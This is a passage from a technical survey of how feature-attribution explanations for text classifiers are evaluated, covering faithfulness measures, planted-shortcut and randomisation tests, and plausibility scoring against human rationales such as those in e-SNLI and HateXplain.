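Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and needed few model runs.

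Zhao and Aletras then compared the normalised forms of these two measures with their soft versions. They used five attribution methods and four datasets: film-review sentences (SST), news articles (AG), abstracts of medical trials (Evidence Inference) and reading-comprehension questions (MultiRC).

| Measure | SST | AG | Evidence Inference | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.416 | 0.315 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
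| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.649 | 0.628 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.344 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.294 | 0.560 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft version did better except for comprehensiveness on MultiRC and sufficiency on AG. Its small gain in comprehensiveness on SST came from DeepLIFT. With integrated gradients, its comprehensiveness on SST was worse, at 0.395 against 0.535.

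### What a diagnosticity of 0.5 means

A measure that chose between explanations at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5. Soft comprehensiveness does slightly better than that, and the other three measures do worse.

The diagnosticity formula counts only pairs in which the real attribution scores strictly higher than the random one, so a tie counts as a failure. This explains the 8% in the last row of Chan and colleagues' table. Removing one token rarely changes the predicted class, so both attributions usually score 0. If the real attribution scores higher in 8% of pairs, lower in 2% and the same in 90%, the measure's diagnosticity is 0.08, even though the real attribution scores higher four times as often as it scores lower.

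In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found the same pattern with explanations written in ordinary language. One of their tests replaces a model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On a fact-checking task, the test's diagnosticity was 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded the change in the prediction score.

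Ties may also have lowered the results for ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency in Zhao and Aletras's experiment. The normalised versions of these metrics count any rise in probability as 0, so two different attributions can both score 0 for comprehensiveness. The paper does not report how many pairs tied. If a quarter did, giving each tie half a point would raise comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.519, almost level with the soft version's 0.529. Part of soft masking's advantage could therefore come from having fewer ties, because random masks rarely lead to exactly equal outputs.

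It is also unclear why comprehensiveness did so much worse than in the earlier study. On SST with BERT, its diagnosticity was 75% in Chan and colleagues' experiment and 41% in Zhao and Aletras's. The treatment of rises may have contributed, and so may the choice of attribution methods, since integrated gradients was the only one used in both studies. Dividing by D₀ can't be the reason, because both attributions in a pair explain the same text and have the same D₀.

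A diagnosticity of 0.529 is too low to call soft comprehensiveness accurate. It would correctly tell a real attribution from random numbers in 53% of cases, and telling two real attributions apart is presumably harder. Such a small advantage over chance could be useful when averaged over thousands of texts if it were consistent, but results varied across datasets, with soft sufficiency at 0.560 on the medical abstracts and 0.294 on the news articles. Zhao and Aletras's significance tests compare the soft measures with the ordinary ones, so they support only a claim of relative improvement.

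### Is a real attribution always better than a random one?

Diagnosticity depends on the assumption that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. But an attribution can be computed from the model and still be inaccurate. For example, reversing the order of a perfect attribution gives scores that depend entirely on the model and are worse than random. LIME's scores for the nap sentence came close to such a reversal, with negative values for both occurrences of "great". Several standard methods also did no better than random removal in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests on images.

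Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, provide evidence from text generation. They adapted the soft measures to generative models, where the probability of any one token among tens of thousands is too sensitive to masking. Instead of the fall in one probability, they used the Hellinger distance between the model's full output distributions before and after masking:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √[Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

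The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The ReAGent paper tested seven standard attribution methods on three tasks, averaging over six GPT and OPT models. Of the 21 averages, 13 were below the random baseline on soft sufficiency, but only one was on soft comprehensiveness. The paper's own method, ReAGent, replaces random sets of tokens with substitutes from RoBERTa and tracks how the prediction changes. It beat the baseline in every average.

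Either many real attributions are less faithful than random ones, or soft sufficiency often gets the comparison wrong. These results can't show which, because they come from the measures whose accuracy is in question. In the first case, even a flawless measure would have a low diagnosticity. If random scores were more faithful in 20% of pairs, it would reach only 0.8, and a measure with a diagnosticity of 1 would be wrong about a fifth of the pairs. Chan and colleagues' theorem allows for this, but they did not measure ε.

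The choice of real attributions may also favour some measures. Leave-one-out and LIME delete words, as comprehensiveness does, which may partly explain why they agree with it.

Zaman and Srivastava avoid random explanations by editing the model. They make one copy of a language model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another copy treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer no, but "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only to the first copy. None of the measures they tested was significantly above 0.5 on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable one, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased, was above 0.5 in all eight cases but significantly so in only five. Edits can fail, as on an analogy task where the edited model gave the higher probability to the explanation that should have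 fitted it in fewer than half of the pairs. The measures are for written explanations, so the results don't carry over directly to attribution scores.

### How higher scores gain an advantage

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the soft measures are biased toward methods whose scores are higher on average. The scores set the probability of keeping each part of the text in the sufficiency test and of masking it in the comprehensiveness test, so a method with higher scores keeps more text in the first and masks more in the second. Both raise its result, whether or not it has identified the right tokens.

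Suppose two methods rank three tokens in the same order, but one gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. In the sufficiency test, the first method keeps 2.4 tokens on average (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) and the second keeps 0.8. If the model's output falls by a third of D₀ for each token masked, the first method scores 0.80 on both soft measures and the second scores 0.27.

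In the extreme case, a method gives every token a score of 1. The sufficiency test then leaves the text intact and the comprehensiveness test sets everything to zero, so the method scores 1 on both, although its explanation contains no information. *Noiser* (2025), a paper on attribution for large language models, still adds the two uncorrected scores together to measure faithfulness. The EvalxNLP library also includes the uncorrected measures.

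One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. For a news report about a softball match, integrated gradients gave all tokens similar scores. Its soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and its soft sufficiency was 0.962, compared with 0.003 and 0.315 for random scores. They consider this a success for the soft measures, which use the whole distribution of scores. But we would expect the same results if almost every scaled score were close to 1.

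Average scores can differ between methods because of the scaling alone, and Zhao and Aletras do not specify how to scale the scores. In the nap sentence, dividing each row by its highest score gives an average of 0.40 for SHAP and 0.50 for Gradient, so Gradient would keep 25% more text than SHAP. Subtracting the lowest score before dividing gives both an average of 0.40.

Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, their own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62, and six other methods kept between 8 and 21. Soft sufficiency was also higher for random scores (0.132) and Grad-ELLM (0.138) than for the other six methods (0.032 to 0.089). Soft comprehensiveness did not follow this pattern, since random scores got 0.005, in the middle of the range for those six methods. This experiment therefore shows the bias clearly only for sufficiency.

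### Keeping the same share for every method

Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores of an attribution to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target share π:

(1/n) · Σ aᵢ^α = π

With π = 0.5, the first method in the three-token example needs α ≈ 3.28, which turns its scores into 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. The second needs α ≈ 0.49, which gives 0.71, 0.46 and 0.33. Each now keeps 1.5 tokens on average, and their attributions are almost identical. Nearly all of the original gap between 0.80 and 0.27 came from the level of the scores.

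This is the right outcome if the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, for example because it depends on the scaling. But the correction also discards some of the information that soft masking was designed to use, because it treats uniformly high scores and uniformly low ones alike. Scores of 0 are also a problem because they stay at 0 under any positive power, so a method that scores 60% of the tokens as 0 can never keep more than 40% of the text.

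One could instead create the random baseline by shuffling each attribution's own scores among the tokens. Shuffling preserves the distribution of scores, including their average, so any difference in the result comes from which tokens receive the high scores. This would remove the bias from diagnosticity tests, but not from comparisons between two real methods.

Huang and Chan repeat their test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks at each, and report the area under the curve. They use the Hellinger distance and randomly mask whole tokens instead of elements of each embedding. Each individual input therefore has some words missing entirely, as in the ordinary tests. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may still differ from natural text.

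### Results on Llama and Mistral

Grad-ELLM is a gradient-based method for generative models. In each attention layer, it measures how strongly the next token's logit responds to each channel of the layer's output. It then scores an input token by how much that token contributes to the influential channels, sets negative scores to 0 and sums the scores from several layers. It took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time inside the model.

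Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests with dynamic and fixed attention. With dynamic attention, the model recomputes its attention weights from the masked text, so masking one word can change how much weight it gives the others. With fixed attention, the model reuses the weights from the original text, so masking changes only the content of the masked tokens. The table shows corrected soft comprehensiveness for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over five datasets.

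| Method | Llama, dynamic | Llama, fixed | Mistral, dynamic | Mistral, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.664 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.526 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.523 | 0.493 | 0.611 |
| Saliency | 0.878 | 0.516 | 0.490 | 0.644 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.511 | 0.499 | 0.601 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.466 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.516 | 0.507 | 0.609 |
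| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.609 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.443 | 0.502 | 0.622 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest average in three of the four columns, but the evidence for it is weaker than these averages suggest. Its lead on Llama with dynamic attention comes from BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). A score above 1 also means that the masked text changed the output more than an all-zero input did, which makes the all-zero input a doubtful reference point. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then used to compare it with other methods, most of which ran with default settings.

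On corrected soft sufficiency with dynamic attention, no method was clearly best. DeepLIFT led on Llama with 0.505, and gradient × input and saliency tied for the lead on Mistral with 0.467. Random scores came last on both models, at 0.427 and 0.365. Comprehensiveness separated real from random attributions less well: random scores beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on Llama, and scored best of all nine on film-review sentences with Mistral. Results were similar on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where random scores came last on sufficiency but beat three real methods on comprehensiveness. These findings reverse the earlier diagnosticity results, in which comprehensiveness did better than sufficiency. The models and the masking differ between the studies, so the correction may not be the only cause.

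Fixing the attention weights changed the rankings. On Llama, Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh on comprehensiveness, while Value Zeroing rose from eighth to first. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM stayed first, but only because of the film-review sentences, on which random scores also beat six of the eight real methods. Fixed attention stays closer to the original prediction because it holds constant how the model combined the words. But it pairs the attention weights of one text with the content of another, a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally. Dynamic attention avoids that mismatch but mixes a word's own contribution with the model's response to its absence.

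## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Removal and masking tests evaluate explanations indirectly, because nobody knows which tokens an ordinary classifier relied on. Researchers can instead train a classifier to rely on tokens they choose, then check whether an attribution method identifies those tokens.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label in the training data but isn't expected to hold elsewhere. Real classifiers learn such rules. BERT models trained on film reviews, for example, largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut, using invented tokens that didn't occur in the original data:

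- **Single token:** "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

They sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to fit the rule. Adding these texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the presence of a special token alone did not reveal the label.

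Two checks establish that the model uses the rule. The model trained on the mixed data had an accuracy of at least 99.7% on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. A model trained only on the original data got 50% on the same test set, which is no better than guessing. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the first model must have relied on the planted tokens.

Precision is the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of tokens in the rule. The table gives averages over film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments. LSTM is an older, recurrent type of network.

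| Method and settings | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, same baseline | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
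| Integrated gradients, logit, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

On BERT, a gradient method can be the best or one of the worst depending on how it reduces each token's gradient vector to one number. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study, which averaged the vector's entries, found single planted tokens only 12–13% of the time. Results for integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline and on whether the logit or the probability was used, but increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little. LIME's average precision on BERT rose from 0.68 with 100 samples to 0.83 with 3,000.

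The gradient norm does well even though gradients can be close to zero when a model is very confident. Precision depends only on how the tokens are ranked, so small gradients don't lower it if the planted tokens still have the largest ones. Bastings and colleagues recommend the norm for finding simple token combinations that BERT has learned. But the norm doesn't show which label a token supports, and all their results come from a single training run per model.

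Good results on a simple rule may not carry over to a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, gradient × input had a precision of 1.0 for single tokens, but only 0.35 for the token-in-context rule in full film reviews. Ordinary language is much more complicated than either rule, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a method would correctly explain how a model classifies an ironic review.

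### When the shortcut is only part of the evidence

A real classifier often combines a shortcut with other evidence, so it is not obvious which token should rank first. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied this with GPT-2 and actors' names. In the training data, one actor appeared only in positive film reviews and another only in negative ones. These names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but replacing the original name in a positive test review with the actor from the negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. The name therefore had a large effect but did not determine every prediction. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review in which the actor was associated with the opposite sentiment.

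Eshuijs and colleagues compared the name's score with that of a random name in the same review, rather than requiring the name to rank first. LIME and their method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their method selects the attention heads that push the output most strongly towards one label and traces this push back to individual tokens. It needs one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME. They designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these shortcuts, so the test probably favours it. They warn that it might give a high score to a full stop because the model has gathered information about the sentence there.

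*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants rules in the model's instructions instead of its training data. A code word in a clinical note overrides the symptoms and determines the classification. The 300 cases include rules that require both of two code words, rules that require either one, and inactive lookalikes such as "velvetwood" beside "velvet". When a note contains both words of an either-word rule, deleting one would not change the classification, so leave-one-out would give each word a score of 0. As with the two occurrences of "great", these scores would correctly describe the effect of each deletion, but they would be useless for finding the rule.

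### Training on random labels

One can also train a model on data in which no token should get a high score. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) gave random labels to sequences of 20 tokens. One dataset consisted of full stops and commas, another of "table", "the" and full stops, and a third of punctuation marks that each occurred once per sequence. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each. As intended, the models did about as well as guessing.

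For each attribution method, Kamp and colleagues counted how often the top score fell on each position and each type of token in 1,000 test sequences. An unbiased method would give even counts. The researchers measured how far the counts were from even with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table averages their results over the three datasets. As in ferret's results for the nap sentence, the row labelled just "integrated gradients" is for the version that doesn't multiply by the input.

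| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

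Gradient had the strongest position bias. Its distance reached 0.66 for ModernBERT in the test with full stops and commas, where it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly over positions in that test, but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT's explanations usually had less position bias than BERT's but more bias towards particular tokens.

Kamp and colleagues expect these biases to come from the attribution methods and not from the models. The evidence only partly supports this. Different methods show different biases on the same model, so the model alone can't explain them all. But a model trained on random labels still computes its output from the text, and that output may actually be more sensitive to the first token. The biases also varied between training runs by more than chance would explain, which suggests that the trained model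 contributes to them. Gradient's bias toward the first token could therefore partly reflect the model's actual sensitivity to it.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these biases. On the punctuation data, both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, including Gradient. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two measures can't detect such biases in a model that has failed to learn its task, although values near zero could help confirm that the model found no accidental pattern. The low values may also have another cause, because the researchers say they tracked the probability of the true label, and the labels here were random. Removing a token that supports the prediction would then lower this probability in about half the texts and raise it in the other half, so the average would be close to zero even for a good explanation.

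A second experiment used real sentences. The models had to detect causal statements, which they learned to do almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences of the same class, and the dataset included all six orders of those sentences. An explanation that depended only on content would therefore have its top token in each sentence position a third of the time. BERT's explanations were biased towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. The biases were generally smaller than on the artificial data. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP.

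### Scrambling the model

Randomisation tests check explanations without planted tokens. If replacing the model's weights with random numbers leaves an explanation unchanged, the explanation can't be describing what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they trained a second model on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its explanations with those of the original.

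Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, so they passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed when the weights did. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute scores stayed similar, and a bird in one image remained recognisable. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

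Text models may behave differently from image models. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised BERT and found that integrated gradients changed as soon as the top layer was randomised, with a median cosine similarity to the original scores close to zero. They suggest that the scores don't retain the input's pattern because each token's score sums products over all the entries of its embedding, where positive and negative values cancel. However, cosine similarity takes signs into account, and the signed correlation had disappeared for images too, so part of the difference between text and images may come from the choice of measure.

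Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, report less reassuring results for four BERT-type models on four datasets. They compared the top 25% of tokens for a trained model with those for a model whose classification layers were random and for a second trained model that made nearly the same predictions. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

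| Method | Trained and random | Two trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 69% | 68% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 64% | 67% |
| Integrated gradients | 50% | 56% |
| KernelSHAP | 29% | 65% |

Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the trained model from the random one. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the pretrained encoder and left the encoder intact. The encoder may determine much of how sensitive the output is to each token, in which case the two models' explanations should be similar. The three gradient-based methods also used norms, which ignore the direction of a token's influence, and randomising the classification layers may change that direction more than it changes the sensitivity.

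Explanations of the random models usually beat random scores in a removal test, which Zafar and colleagues also count as a failure. For BERT on film-review sentences, the prediction changed after removing 26% of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. But a random network also computes its output from the text, so a faithful explanation should identify the tokens that affect it. The result does show that a good removal score is not evidence that the model learned anything sensible.

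Passing a randomisation test doesn't show that a method is faithful, since a method that returned new random numbers each time would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that random noise in an explanation can improve its test result. It also shows that randomising the top layers leaves some patterns of activity in the network almost unchanged, so a good explanation may rightly keep some similarity. The result can also depend on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Failure is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it isn't conclusive unless the explanation ignores the weights altogether.

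### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should turn such comparisons into statistical tests. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once.

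The proposed test applies the same explanation method to the trained network and to B randomised copies. A statistic T measures how well each explanation fits its network, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper's experiments use probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. On every layer of BERT, sentiment probes did much better than guessing, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of probes on randomised copies.

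The paper doesn't try the test on attributions. It suggests setting T to the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions, but a perfect explanation could then fail the test. If each intervention deletes one token, leave-one-out scores match the effects by construction, so every random network would tie with the trained one, giving p = 1. With a planted shortcut, a better statistic is the precision with which the method finds the planted tokens. A faithful method should have high precision on the trained network and low precision on random ones.

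Random networks can't help when several explanations fit the same model equally well, which the paper considers the more serious problem. In its example, a model has two internal parts, A and B, that each copy the input, and it outputs 1 if either part is 1. Explanations that name only A, only B, or both all reproduce every output. Preferring the shortest explanation leaves a tie between A and B. But when each part is separately set to 0 or 1, only the explanation that names both predicts all the resulting outputs.

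## Measuring plausibility against human annotations

Plausibility tests compare an attribution with human judgement. Annotators mark the words they consider evidence for a text's label, and a score measures how closely the attribution matches their marks. Scoring doesn't require running the model on shortened texts, but the result depends on who marked the words and what instructions they followed.

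### How annotators mark their evidence

Three datasets are standard for text classifiers: Movie Reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI.

The rationales in Movie Reviews were originally meant to train better classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, took 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of them highlighted evidence in 1,800 of the reviews, averaging 8.55 phrases per review. Annotators were given the correct label and asked to mark the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it, with the advice "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything". DeYoung and colleagues report that the rationales cover about 9% of the words in the training reviews. When they collected exhaustive annotations for 50 reviews for ERASER, the share was 19%.

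*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers, not always those who had chosen that label, highlighted the parts of the post that could justify it. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and posts average 23.4 tokens. Normal posts have no highlights, so the dataset can't be used to test explanations of why a model classified a post as normal.

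*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added rationales to SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers saw the correct label and highlighted the words they considered essential to it. In the contradictory pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the highlighted words are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Training pairs have one annotation each, and validation and test pairs have three.

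The highlighting rules for e-SNLI depended on the label. Workers had to mark at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could mark only the hypothesis. An attribution that assigns importance to a premise word in a neutral pair therefore gets a lower plausibility score, even if the model used that word.

DeYoung and colleagues reported that 27% of words in e-SNLI were marked. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that the share was close to 40% for entailment pairs but only 16% for neutral pairs. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reported 18% overall, but used highlights only for entailment and contradiction. Leaving out neutral pairs should have raised the share, so the studies probably counted words differently.

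### From marked words to a score

Annotators mark whole words, but a transformer may split a word into several tokens. The ferret library treats every piece of a marked word as marked. If a model splits the marked word "empty-handed" into three tokens, an attribution that gives a high score only to "empty" matches only one of the three marked tokens. One can instead combine the pieces' scores into a word score, but the ranking then depends on the method. Pieces scoring 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 rank above a word scoring 0.3 if one adds their scores, but below it if one takes the maximum.

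The next step is to turn the attribution into a rationale of k tokens. Like ERASER, ferret sets k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Mathew and colleagues use the top five tokens because the human rationales in their dataset average about five tokens.

Token F1 then combines two shares:

precision = tokens in both rationales / tokens in the attribution's rationale

recall = tokens in both rationales / tokens in the human rationale

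token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision, divides the number of tokens in both rationales by the number in at least one. IOU-F1 adds a threshold. In ERASER, a highlighted passage matches a human-marked passage if their IOU is more than 0.5, and the F1 score is calculated from the shares of passages that match. Some later papers apply this threshold to all the selected tokens in a text at once and report the share of texts that exceed it. ferret's description of its IOU score includes no threshold.

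For whole sets of tokens, IOU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the pass mark of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of two thirds. A fixed k can make that score impossible. With k = 5, even a perfect ranking fails if the annotator marked only two tokens, because the IOU is at most 2/5. It also fails if the annotator marked ten or more.

These choices can change which model looks better. In Mathew and colleagues' results, BERT's attention weights had a higher token F1 than a recurrent network with attention (0.497 compared with 0.369) but a lower IOU-F1 (0.130 compared with 0.167).

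The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing k. One lowers a threshold through the scores, calculates precision and recall at each setting, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A common way to calculate it is average precision:

average precision = (1/m) · Σ precision at the rank of each marked token

Here m is the number of marked tokens. The result is 1 if every marked token ranks above every unmarked one. Random scores get more than 0, and they do better when annotators mark a larger share of the text. In DeYoung and colleagues' results on e-SNLI, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.357, compared with 0.416 for gradients and 0.513 for LIME. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, random scores got 0.594 and beat both methods.

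### Scoring the nap sentence

The sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" doesn't come from an annotated dataset, so suppose an annotator marked "great nap" as the rationale. The table shows the scores for k = 2 and k = 3.

| k | Method | Tokens selected | Token F1 | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gradient | "nap", "movie" | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Partition SHAP | "Great", "great" | 0.50 | 0.33 |
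| 3 | Gradient | "nap", "movie", "great" | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Partition SHAP | "Great", "great", "movie" | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Gradient and SHAP tie when each selects two tokens (k = 2). With three tokens, Gradient's F1 score is twice SHAP's, and its IOU exceeds the threshold.

Gradient ranks "nap" first and the second "great" third. Precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.83. SHAP ranks "nap" last, where precision is 2/7, and gives both occurrences of "great" a score of 0.35. If the marked "great" is ranked first, average precision is (1 + 2/7) / 2 = 0.64. If it is ranked second, average precision is (1/2 + 2/7) / 2 = 0.39. Lowering a threshold admits both tokens at once, which also gives 0.39. Rounding may have created this tie, but software still needs a rule for handling ties.

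The mean score over all possible rankings of the seven tokens is 0.48, so SHAP's result is close to chance. Gradient's result is better, but about one in ten random rankings would do at least as well. Because a single short sentence is such weak evidence about a method, researchers average over many texts.

### When the model is wrong

The annotator in this example marked evidence for Negative, but both attributions explain Positive. If the annotator had marked "Great movie", the strongest evidence for Positive, Gradient's average precision would be 0.50 and SHAP's would be 0.58 or 0.83, depending on how the tie is broken.

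In all three datasets, the rationales justify the label assigned to the text, so this mismatch arises whenever the model is wrong. Errors are common on HateXplain, where Mathew and colleagues' BERT model classified 69% of posts correctly. Atanasova and colleagues avoid the mismatch by computing attributions for the correct class, whatever the model predicted. For the nap sentence, that would mean explaining Negative, although a user would want the model's actual prediction explained. Another option is to score only correct predictions, but this leaves out the errors that developers most need to understand.

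Some apparent model errors may come from mistakes in the labels. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model disagreed with HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 problematic, for example because a post labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the result doesn't show how many labels are wrong overall, but a rationale that justifies a doubtful label is also doubtful.

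### When the marks are incomplete or the model uses other evidence

Movie Reviews annotators were asked to mark only enough evidence to be convincing. If a review contains ten equally good reasons and the annotator marks five, an attribution that picks out all ten has a precision of 0.5. The difference between 9% and 19% of words marked suggests that gaps of this size are realistic, although the two figures come from different sets of reviews. Exhaustive annotations reduce the problem, but annotators can still overlook evidence.

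A plausibility score may also be low because the explanation correctly describes the model. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that saw only the hypothesis of each SNLI pair predicted the label correctly 67% of the time. Certain words help predict the label, such as "sleeping", which appears mostly in contradictions. A faithful explanation of such a model would attribute nothing to the premise. But annotators had to mark at least one premise word in every contradiction pair, so the explanation could never reach full recall on those pairs. The planted tokens "#0" and "#1" are a more extreme case, because no annotator would mark them as evidence of sentiment. A method that found them perfectly would have high precision in the shortcut test and a plausibility score near zero.

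A low plausibility score can be due to the model, the attribution method or the annotations. Comparing several methods on the same model and annotated texts isolates the effect of the method, but it shows only which method agrees best with the annotators. That method may not be the most faithful. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with annotators doesn't necessarily mean the attribution scores explain the prediction. They measure agreement because they assume that users find explanations that match the annotations easier to understand, which user studies would need to test.

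### How much annotators agree

Different people mark different words, even when they agree on the label. Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators on a sample of reviews. The least thorough marked 5 phrases per review and the most thorough marked 11. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80% of the least thorough annotator's phrases, but the least thorough marked at least part of only 40% of the most thorough annotator's. In four cases, one annotator used a phrase to support a positive label and another used at least part of it to support a negative one. One of these phrases was "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

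DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' marks with the majority vote for each token. The average F1 score was 0.80 on both Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, which is a rough guide to how well a method could be expected to do. The score is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own marks count towards the majority.

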